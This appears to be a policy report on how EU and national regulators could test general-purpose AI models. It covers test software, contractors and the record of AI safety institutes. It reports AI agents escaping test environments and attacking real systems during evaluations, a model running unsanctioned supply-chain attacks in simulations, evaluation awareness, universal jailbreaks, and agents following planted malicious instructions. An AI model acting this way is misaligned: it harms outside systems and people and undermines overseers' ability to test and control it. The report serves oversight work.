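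The Commission may find it harder to hire the outside groups that now evaluate models inside OpenAI and Anthropic, because it must consider any contracts an outside expert has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. These groups are among the few with recent experience of this work, and all of them have such contracts. The rule is sensible, but it shrinks an already small pool of experts. The Commission can instead appoint members of its scientific panel directly, choose from a standing list or hire experts through ordinary public procurement.

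### Secrets and providers outside the EU

A model's weights may be the most valuable thing its developer owns, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. An authority that stored a copy would become a target. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can avoid storing a copy by requiring access to the computers where the model already runs. The evaluators then depend on the provider's machines, which is another reason for the rule on logging.

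Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. These checks matter because evaluators can be attacked. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. In June, ENISA and Anthropic were still working out how the agency could use Mythos securely, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

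Secrets can also leak through the case file. If the Commission accuses a provider, that provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, under terms that forbid sharing confidential documents with their client. Anyone who volunteers documents, such as a rival company or an evaluator, accepts that these people may see them. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm.

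Most of the leading providers are outside the EU. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and that the Commission can fine it just for refusing information. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the duty to supply information for an evaluation can fall on the provider's representative in the EU. But a representative's office in Dublin or Brussels will not have the model's weights, so the Commission's real leverage is the company's wish to keep selling in Europe.

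That leverage may fail if another government forbids the company to cooperate. In 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and the related Fable 5. Anthropic had to switch both models off worldwide, even for its own staff outside the United States, according to Techzine. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. If a similar order were in force during an evaluation under Article 92, the provider would have to break either US or EU law. The Commission could keep the model off the EU market, but it could not make the company give evaluators access.

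The AI Office can test its own copy of an open-weight model from abroad, but it needs the developer's help to see the training data or the logs. A developer with no office or paying customers in Europe has little reason to help.

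## Building, sharing or buying the test tools

An authority that has access to a model still needs a laboratory to test it in. To test toys, it can hire one that already owns the machines for twisting, pulling and dropping them. Laboratories that can test a general-purpose model are much rarer, although some of the basic tools are free.

A laboratory that tests general-purpose AI models needs software that gives a model tasks and records what it does. It also needs isolated computers on which the model can run commands without reaching outside systems. The tasks are usually harder to get than the software, because the most useful ones are unpublished. Experts have to grade at least some of the answers, and the laboratory must store the tasks and answers securely, especially if they concern weapons.

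A laboratory can test a model hosted by its provider using ordinary computers, because the model runs on the provider's machines. Running a large open-weight model such as Mistral Large 3 requires a server with about eight specialised chips, which the laboratory can rent for a few tens of dollars an hour.

### One evaluation, from task to score

The UK AI Security Institute released its own testing software, Inspect, in 2024. Its open-source licence lets authorities use it for free, and the OECD's *Inspect* lists governments among the software's intended users.

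An evaluation in Inspect has three parts, as the UK AI Security Institute explains in its documentation. The dataset contains the tasks, the solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model, and the scorer grades the answer. One of the institute's examples is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice computer system. A run goes like this:

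1. Inspect starts a Docker container, which is a closed-off environment with its own files and programs.
2. It sends the model the instructions and a list of tools, in this case a command line.
3. The model replies with a command. Inspect runs the command inside the container and sends back the output, and the model chooses its next command.
4. When the model submits an answer, the scorer checks whether it contains the hidden text. The model gets up to three attempts.
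5. Inspect saves the whole exchange in a log.

Evaluators have to read at least some of the logs because a model can score zero for different reasons. The exercise may have been too hard, the model may have refused to try, or the container may have been missing a program the model needed.

Containers also become less secure as models get better at hacking. A container shares the core of the operating system with the computer it runs on, so a skilled model might break out. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment before they broke into Hugging Face, and an authority that tested such agents carelessly could cause a similar incident. Inspect also works with Proxmox, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Proxmox can run complete virtual computers, which are harder to escape from than containers.

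The exercise is easy to grade because the answer either contains the hidden text or doesn't, but a conversation with a teddy bear is much harder. When answers vary a lot in wording, Inspect can use a second model to grade them, as in another of the institute's examples. For a toy like Kumma, the authority could give the second model each conversation and a written description of what is unsuitable for a small child.

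The grader will make mistakes, which matter most when bad replies are rare. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model gives bad replies in 2% of conversations with the toy company's instructions and 1% without them. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, the measured rates will be about 3% and 2%. The assessor would then need about 3,900 conversations of each kind, instead of 2,300, to detect the difference. Experts therefore have to grade a sample themselves to find out how often the grader is wrong.

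### What a test costs to run

The computing cost of a test is often small. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of AI agents, or less than $2 a run. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

The original Kumma comparison, with 4,600 conversations, would cost even less, about $800 if each conversation had 20 exchanges, with 100 tokens from the child and 150 from the bear in each. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average. Because the software resends the conversation so far with every new message, the model would read 50,000 to 60,000 tokens per conversation and write 3,000. The estimate uses OpenAI's 2025 prices for GPT-4o, which were $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

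Human graders would cost far more. Each conversation would be about 3,750 words and take about 15 minutes to read, so one person would need 1,150 hours, or 30 working weeks, to read them all. If a grader model did most of the grading and a person checked 300 conversations, the checking would take that person about two weeks.

Long tasks cost more. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test is a simulated company network, and the institute put the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on it at $168 (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, December 2026). Fifty such runs would cost $8,400, still less than the German regulator spends on one specialist in a month. Building the network would take several specialists much longer than a month.

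### What public tests leave out

The institute also offers Inspect Evals, a package of ready-made tests. An authority that adopts it can get its first results within days. But most of these tests are public, and public tests are often a poor match for the risks regulators care about.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, tried to measure how poorly public benchmarks match the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to how model providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code lists capabilities and tendencies that can contribute to systemic risk, which the researchers sorted into 13 capabilities and nine tendencies. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mark which of these each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks tested. A question could count for more than one.

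| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Ability to help with cyberattacks | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Ability to act autonomously | 5 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |
| Ability to copy or improve itself | 0 |
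| Ability to do AI research | 0 |

The researchers also grouped these categories by type of risk and found 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation but only 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because it includes all the questions about bias and all those about making things up. Many of those about making things up are ordinary exam questions, which the researchers counted because a wrong answer is a false statement.

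The large numbers in the table are also inflated. About 59% of the questions come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The MMLU test has only about 14,000 questions, but the study counts 115,700, which matches the size of the full download, including nearly 100,000 practice questions.

The small numbers are less certain than they look. The researchers checked the language model's sorting against experts' judgements on 597 questions and found good agreement overall. But if only 31 of nearly 195,000 questions concern cyberattacks, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the check can't show how reliably the model identifies such questions. Still, it is very plausible that exam questions don't test whether a model can copy itself.

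The bigger limitation is the choice of benchmarks. The researchers left out specialised tests of dangerous capabilities, such as those by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic both use them. Their study is good evidence that an authority can't rely on the best-known general benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone has already built better tests for weapons or hacking.

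### How fast tests wear out

Even a well-chosen test loses its value, sometimes because its questions end up in the training data. Prandi and colleagues cite evidence that many leading models have memorised parts of two well-known mathematics tests. A model can then score well by recalling answers to problems it could not have solved.

Tests also become too easy. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, is one of the six benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP*. The best model scored 8% in early 2025, according to the exam's creators, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools. Hacking tests have become too easy even faster. In April 2026, a model beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended practice network for the first time. In December, OpenAI's models completed the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Euronews' *OpenAI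 models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026).

Once every strong model passes a test, an authority can no longer use it to tell which of them is more dangerous. The authority should therefore expect to replace its hardest tasks about once a year, and its hacking tasks perhaps more often. Toy laboratories don't have this problem with their test for loose magnets, because it doesn't become easier to pass over time.

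Keeping tasks secret slows the first kind of wear but not the second. In the summer of 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started a voluntary testing programme that compares models on hidden data. Bennet (2026) explains in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that the data is hidden to keep it out of training. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme would not yet help anyone assess the model behind a talking toy.

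An authority also has to do its own elicitation. Inspect supplies standard solvers, but the authority must find the instructions and tools that suit a particular model and decide how many attempts to give it. The number of attempts can greatly change the result. A model that completes an exercise in 5% of attempts will usually fail if it gets one try, but has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 tries (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

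### What public bodies have built themselves

The EU AI Office (2026) says it is designing the tools, methods and evaluation framework for enforcing the AI Act. It has published little about the tools, which is reasonable for private tests but makes them hard for outsiders to judge. More is known about its work on methods. The European Commission runs a network of evaluation experts that grew out of a workshop in December 2024, with more than 70 organisations taking part.

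The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has studied how to use safety benchmarks to identify systemic risks. In February 2026, it and the AI Office published a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can provide useful information about risks without overburdening companies, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). This research should help the Office decide how much testing it can reasonably ask for, but it doesn't replace a stock of ready-to-run test tasks.

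ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing two advanced models since September, partly to improve the EU's own security (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026, *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*). Testing whether a model helps defenders find holes in their own systems may involve many of the same tools as an enforcement case, but it answers a different question. ENISA also has no power to enforce the rules on models.

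National product-safety authorities have shown little sign of building laboratories for general-purpose models. France has some of the needed expertise, spread across separate public bodies. A government unit called PEReN lends data scientists to regulators, and the national testing laboratory, LNE, evaluates AI and tests toys and other consumer products. Since 2025, both have belonged to INESIA, a national network for evaluating AI.

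### Shared facilities

Few of the EU's smaller countries could justify a laboratory of their own, so sharing one makes sense. Regulation 2019/1020 already provides for Union testing facilities, which test products for authorities, give technical advice and develop new methods of analysis.

Article 84 of the AI Act extends this idea to AI. The Commission must designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure" to do the same tasks, according to the European Commission's *Article 84*. The structure must also give independent advice to the Commission, national authorities and the European Artificial Intelligence Board on request. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84*. There is little sign that the Commission has designated a structure yet.

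It is also unclear whether such a structure could test a general-purpose model separately from a product. The tasks in Regulation 2019/1020 concern products, and the preamble of the AI Act refers to enforcement "as regards AI systems", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures* shows. On that reading, a toy-safety authority could submit a talking toy bear for testing but not GPT-4o. However, the article itself uses the broader phrase "in the area of AI", and the Commission, which supervises models, may also ask for advice. Even if models could be tested, a shared laboratory would have no better access to GPT-4o than the authority that sent the case.

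The EU already has four testing and experimentation facilities, but none specialises in general-purpose models. They started in 2023 with a combined budget of more than €220 million from the EU and member states, and they cover healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. A company can use them to try out a product in realistic conditions, such as a robot in a factory, before selling it. Because the facilities mainly serve developers, a market surveillance authority would have to arrange its own terms to use them.

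### The AI Office's contracts

The AI Office has turned to contractors for most of the specialised tests. In May 2025, the Commission opened a tender that MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) valued at €9 million and the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put at exactly €9,080,000. The tender is worth about 4% of the budget of the four testing and experimentation facilities.

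The work has six parts, called lots. Five of them each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar tasks for all five. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what thresholds to use. It then builds new tests that are private to the Commission, adapts public ones, and writes a standard procedure and report template.

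The Office can also order more complex work, such as red-teaming or an uplift study. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for it, when they use the model. The sixth lot pays for software, cloud computing and methods for testing agents.

These teams have announced that they won contracts:

| Risk area | Leader | Others in the team |
|---|---|---|
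| CBRN threats | FAR.AI | SecureBio, SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| Cyberattacks | Capgemini | Wavestone, LNE |
| Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, will work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). It is also a red-teaming subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, began work in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028.

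The cyber contract was the last of the three to become public. Capgemini (2026), a French consulting and technology company, announced it on 5 November. The consortium it leads will model new kinds of attack, develop evaluation tools and carry out technical evaluations on demand. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that the consortium aims to standardise tests of how well models find security holes and attack systems. The announcement came 18 months after the tender opened and nearly four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the AI Office probably had little help from the consortium when it first dealt with the break-in.

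The contracts are small for what they cover. If the Commission split the money evenly between the six lots over three years, each lot would get about €500,000 a year. That would pay for four or five specialists at the German regulator's staff costs, and probably fewer at a consultancy's rates. An uplift study with paid participants and expert graders could use up much of a year's money.

LNE's role may matter more for product safety than the size of the contract suggests, because a laboratory that tests toys will now also help to test advanced models for the AI Office. If LNE can use the same staff and methods for national authorities, they might eventually be able to hire it to test talking toys as easily as they now hire a laboratory to test magnets. But the new tests will be private to the Commission, so national authorities would presumably need the Commission's permission to use them.

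### Contractors who also work for AI companies

Many of the people who can build these tests learned how by working with AI companies. OpenAI's 2025 report on GPT-5 lists FAR.AI and SecureBio among the company's outside testers. Capgemini helps businesses adopt AI and partners with model providers, including Mistral and OpenAI.

A contractor in this position may hesitate to give a harsh verdict on a company that could hire it next year. It may also know private tasks that would be valuable to that company, and even an accidental leak would ruin them. An organisation that writes tests for both sides may miss the same weaknesses in both sets. If a provider has spent years improving its safeguards against SecureBio's questions, for example, new questions by the same people may not reveal the weaknesses that remain.

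Governments also share these experts. SecureBio had an earlier contract for biological tests with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). In October 2025, Britain's technology department paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review the UK AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods (DSIT, 2025). Sharing experts spreads useful experience, but it could also lead regulators in different countries to make the same mistake without noticing.

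EU procurement rules give the Commission some protection by allowing it to turn down a bidder whose conflicting interests could harm its work. It must also consider outside experts' recent contracts with AI providers when it appoints them to evaluate a model under Article 92. Teaming a public laboratory such as LNE with private consultancies may help too. The AI Office could go further by writing some tasks itself and not showing them to any contractor. If a model did much better on the contractors' tasks than on the Office's equally hard ones, that would suggest the contractors' tasks had leaked.

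The AI Office is also developing a way to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In June 2026, the European Commission invited experts to help with the criteria. It chose 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended an online workshop on 15 July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, gives the Office's current view that an evaluator should know the risk area, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The workshop participants generally liked the proposal but asked for clarifications and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence.

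Financial independence is probably the hardest criterion to score. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one provider clearly depends on it, but one that earns 5% from each of six providers may be just as reluctant to upset the industry. An evaluator that takes no money from providers is easier to trust, but it needs another source of funding.

The scores apply to the outside evaluators that providers use to meet their duties under the Act and the code of practice. They don't automatically apply to the AI Office's contractors, although some organisations do both kinds of work. FAR.AI, for example, could test a model for its provider and soon afterwards test it for the Commission.

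## What AI safety institutes have managed to test

The AI Office's contractors started work only recently and have published almost no results. Safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models but usually can't regulate them, have been testing models since 2023. Their record is the best evidence of what a public authority can find out about a model and what happens afterwards.

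### From safety to security

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The British institute at first planned to study harms such as bias, misinformation, weapons and cyberattacks. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on national security and crime. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

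ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its findings, and Congress began asking why in August.

Both bodies belong to an international network that started in 2024 and has ten members, including the EU. The network too has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It completed its first guide to good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

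An institute that concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks has less reason to check whether a model will discuss bondage with a small child. Most of the evaluations below therefore concern dangers that would count as systemic under the AI Act, and an authority with a case like Kumma would have to adapt the methods used in these evaluations.

### Hacking a simulated company

On 1 December 2026, the British institute published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers had planted a weak route for models to find in the institute's earlier networks, but they planted none in Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit a way in by itself.

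The institute spent five months on the network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute tested a then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. All three models ran with their cyber safeguards off and without human help.

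| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

Twelve successes in a row are hard to get by luck. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence, because the institute acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

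Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains the test's limits well. Nobody was defending the network, so the institute can't say whether the models would have avoided detection. The network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended, rather as if an attacker already had a foothold, although the models still had no login details. The institute plans to test with and without the extra access separately next time.

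These limits mostly concern how well the result would transfer to a real company. The institute also calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a different set-up might have brought out more ability.

Because the safeguards were off, the test could not show how easily a criminal could use the public version. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

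### Biology and chemistry

In May 2024, the British institute published one of the earliest and clearest results on biological and chemical risk. It tested five language models, which it identified only by colours, on more than 600 biology and chemistry questions written by experts. It kept the questions private. Several of the models answered about as well as people with PhD-level training.

This showed the government that the models had a lot of knowledge, but not whether they would help somebody make a weapon. Finding that out takes an uplift study, because a person who already has the textbooks may gain little from a model trained on them.

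The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that non-experts with access to AI models were nearly five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure as those who had only the internet. This is much better evidence of risk than a quiz score, but it does not show that the same people could carry out the plan, since laboratory work also takes equipment, materials and practice.

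### Getting past the safeguards

The same report measured the strength of safeguards by how long experts needed to defeat them. The experts looked for a "universal jailbreak" for biological misuse, meaning a method that gets a model to answer harmful questions across the whole subject instead of one at a time. They found one in about ten minutes on one model, but needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

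Safeguards can improve quickly when a developer works on them, but the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

Hours of expert effort are a useful measure of a model's safeguards because they help indicate who could get past them. Seven hours would deter a casual user, but probably not a determined group. The figure is also rather unreliable, because it depends on the testers' skill and on how much the developer tells them about its defences. Once somebody publishes a working method, the next person may need only a few minutes.

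A toy authority could use much the same approach by recording how long each of several testers has to chat with a toy bear before it brings up something unsuitable. PIRG found that toys' safeguards weakened in longer conversations, which suggests that the time would vary a good deal between toys.

### Chinese models

The American centre compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 benchmarks and published the results in September 2025. It downloaded the DeepSeek weights and ran those models itself.

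The largest differences between the DeepSeek and American models were in security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

The comparison may have been a little unfair to DeepSeek, because a company that runs a model for its customers can add filters, whereas downloaded weights come with none. But a toy company that downloads the same weights gets no filters either, so a product-safety authority is right to test the model without them. The Commerce Department also presented the results as a reason to prefer American AI, which makes them harder to use as neutral evidence, though other laboratories can download the same files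 and check the results.

In July 2026 the British and American bodies assessed a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), their benchmarks included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known security hole into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models, which the assessment did not name, averaged 76.2%.

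Even a gap that large can close within months in this field. The AI Security Institute found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. If the lag stays at four to seven months on harder tests, a model that anyone can download could match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027, and its users could remove the safeguards.

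The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. In principle, this applies to models from any country.

### How far testers agree

The international network of AI safety institutes has run three joint exercises to see how close AI testers can get to the consistency expected of physical measurements. Laboratories in different countries should get nearly the same result when they measure the same magnet, for example.

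In the first joint test, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, false statements and use of several languages. In the second, early the next year, Singapore led participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Both people and a language model graded the answers.

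The strength of the safeguards varied between languages and types of harm, as did the automatic grader's agreement with human judgement. A toy authority in Finland or Greece should therefore be careful about relying on an English test that found no problems, and should have people check a sample of the grades in its own language.

The multilingual exercise could not show whether two laboratories would get the same result from the same test. Each language had its own prompts and human graders, so a difference between two countries' scores could have come from the model or from the testers. The third exercise, on AI agents, focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores. Product laboratories check their consistency more directly, by measuring identical samples and comparing the readings. AI testers could do the same by using the same model weights, questions and grading guide, then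 publishing how much their results differed.

Tests of closed models provide a little evidence. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint pre-release evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model solved 13 of the 40 American hacking exercises (32.5%), one fewer than the best comparison model (35%). On the British apprentice-level exercises it solved 36%, compared with 29% for the best comparison model. The institutes agreed that it was roughly level with its strongest rivals, but the ranking depended on whose exercises they used.

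They also agreed about the safeguards, which both of them routinely got past.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack outside targets without permission during a cybersecurity exercise. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so no real system was at risk, and OpenAI's filters for hacking were off. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked such targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), the model carried out supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people build into their own, in 29.2% of the simulations.

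OpenAI, however, found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

Both findings could be true, because a model can behave better on average across many situations but worse in one kind. The institute chose its scenario because agents had recently gone wrong in just that way. The percentage therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the testers write, and doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. A model may also recognise that it is in a simulation, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result.

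Chance also causes some apparent disagreements. In the spring of 2026, the institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", an easier simulated network whose attack takes 32 steps. The earlier version completed it in three of ten attempts and the later version in six, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions that succeeded nine times between them would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time. The later version also completed a second network that no earlier model had passed, which is better evidence that it had improved.

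ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% on the institute's hardest short hacking tasks. Although the headline put GPT-5.5 ahead, the institute reportedly described the difference as within the margin of error.

### What the tests changed

The institutes have got developers to fix weaknesses in their products. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them together to take control of the computer session and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute tested safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports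 of weaknesses, some of which led to changes in the product or its filters.

Anthropic gave a similar account that month. The two bodies had tested the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure the filters instead of just blocking that method. Both accounts come from companies with an interest in showing that they listen, but they are credible because they describe specific faults and what the companies did about them.

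Releases that a developer delayed because of an institute's result are much harder to find. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected industry partners, but it cited its own concerns about cybersecurity. The British institute's finding that the model could complete The Last Ones gave outside support to that decision.

Changes to risk ratings are also hard to trace to an institute. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that rating for its forthcoming model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It published the rating on 17 November, four days after the institute finished testing the model. The institute's results, published two weeks later, supported the rating. OpenAI also launched the model with tighter safeguards for riskier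 requests, but nothing public shows whether the institute's work led to them.

In what may be the most telling case, a government body found before release that GPT-6 Astra was more prone than its predecessors to unauthorised attacks, which had just caused several real incidents. The decision to release the model was OpenAI's, and it went ahead. The company may have been right, since its filters were off in the test and its own results pointed the other way.

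Some models reach the public before an institute tests them. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave it to the British institute only afterwards. *Time* reported this in August 2025, when 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a promise on safety testing. The American centre tested the DeepSeek models after anyone could download them. A warning at that stage can still help buyers choose, but nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

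### The case against voluntary testing

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the British institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. They worry that it still depends on developers' goodwill, and they think this arrangement is now under threat.

Depending on a developer's goodwill also means accepting its timetable. The institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before the launch. This was enough to run an existing test, but that test had taken five months to build. If the results had raised a new question, the institute would hardly have had time to design another evaluation. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess its latest models, though it had sometimes allowed months for earlier models.

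Publication is selective too. The British institute did not name the five models in its 2024 study, so buyers could not use the results to choose between them. The American centre's decision to stop publishing is more serious, especially as the White House has become more involved in running it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might soften its findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence. Outsiders can't judge which view is right without seeing the findings.

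The institutes say developers cooperate with them because they can't punish developers. A company might be slower to give an authority that could fine it a version of its model without safeguards, or details of its defences. Britain's AI Security Institute has said it wants to keep this role. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It hopes instead to agree good practice with them, which could later form the basis of formal standards.

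The argument is strong where both sides want the same thing. A developer has good reason to close a security hole before criminals find it, and an informal warning will probably get that done faster than a legal notice. The argument is weaker where safety would delay a launch. The institutes can only give advice in that situation, and their record contains no clear case of advice alone stopping a major release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

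### The gaps the institute sees itself

The British institute published two accounts of its own difficulties in October 2026. In the account on good practice, dated 12 October, it warned that AI progress had outpaced several methods that developers and others use to manage risk and oversee advanced models. It also noted that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

Models can cause harm before release, which is a problem for any system built around a pre-release check. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and one of the models behind them was not yet on sale. An institute that receives a nearly finished model a week before launch can't prevent harm that happens months earlier. It would need some insight into how the company tests and uses models internally, which is closer to embedded evaluation than to a laboratory test.

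The other account, from 1 October, dealt with the institute's own security. The institute had given AI agents internet access during one of its hacking evaluations because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and used that access to take sustained action against real people and systems. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests.

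The AI Security Institute then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing around the end of September. Zero Energy ran with no internet access.

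If this can happen at probably the best-equipped public laboratory in the field, a product-safety authority should not expect to test hacking agents safely with basic equipment and a few new staff. It also has to weigh realism against safety, because cutting off the internet makes an accident much less likely but removes a tool that a real attacker would use.

### What a product-safety authority could copy

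The DeepSeek evaluation is probably the easiest to copy. An authority that has concerns about an open-weight model in a toy can download the model, put the same questions to it and to several rival models, and publish the questions and results. The authority needs no agreement with the developer to do this.

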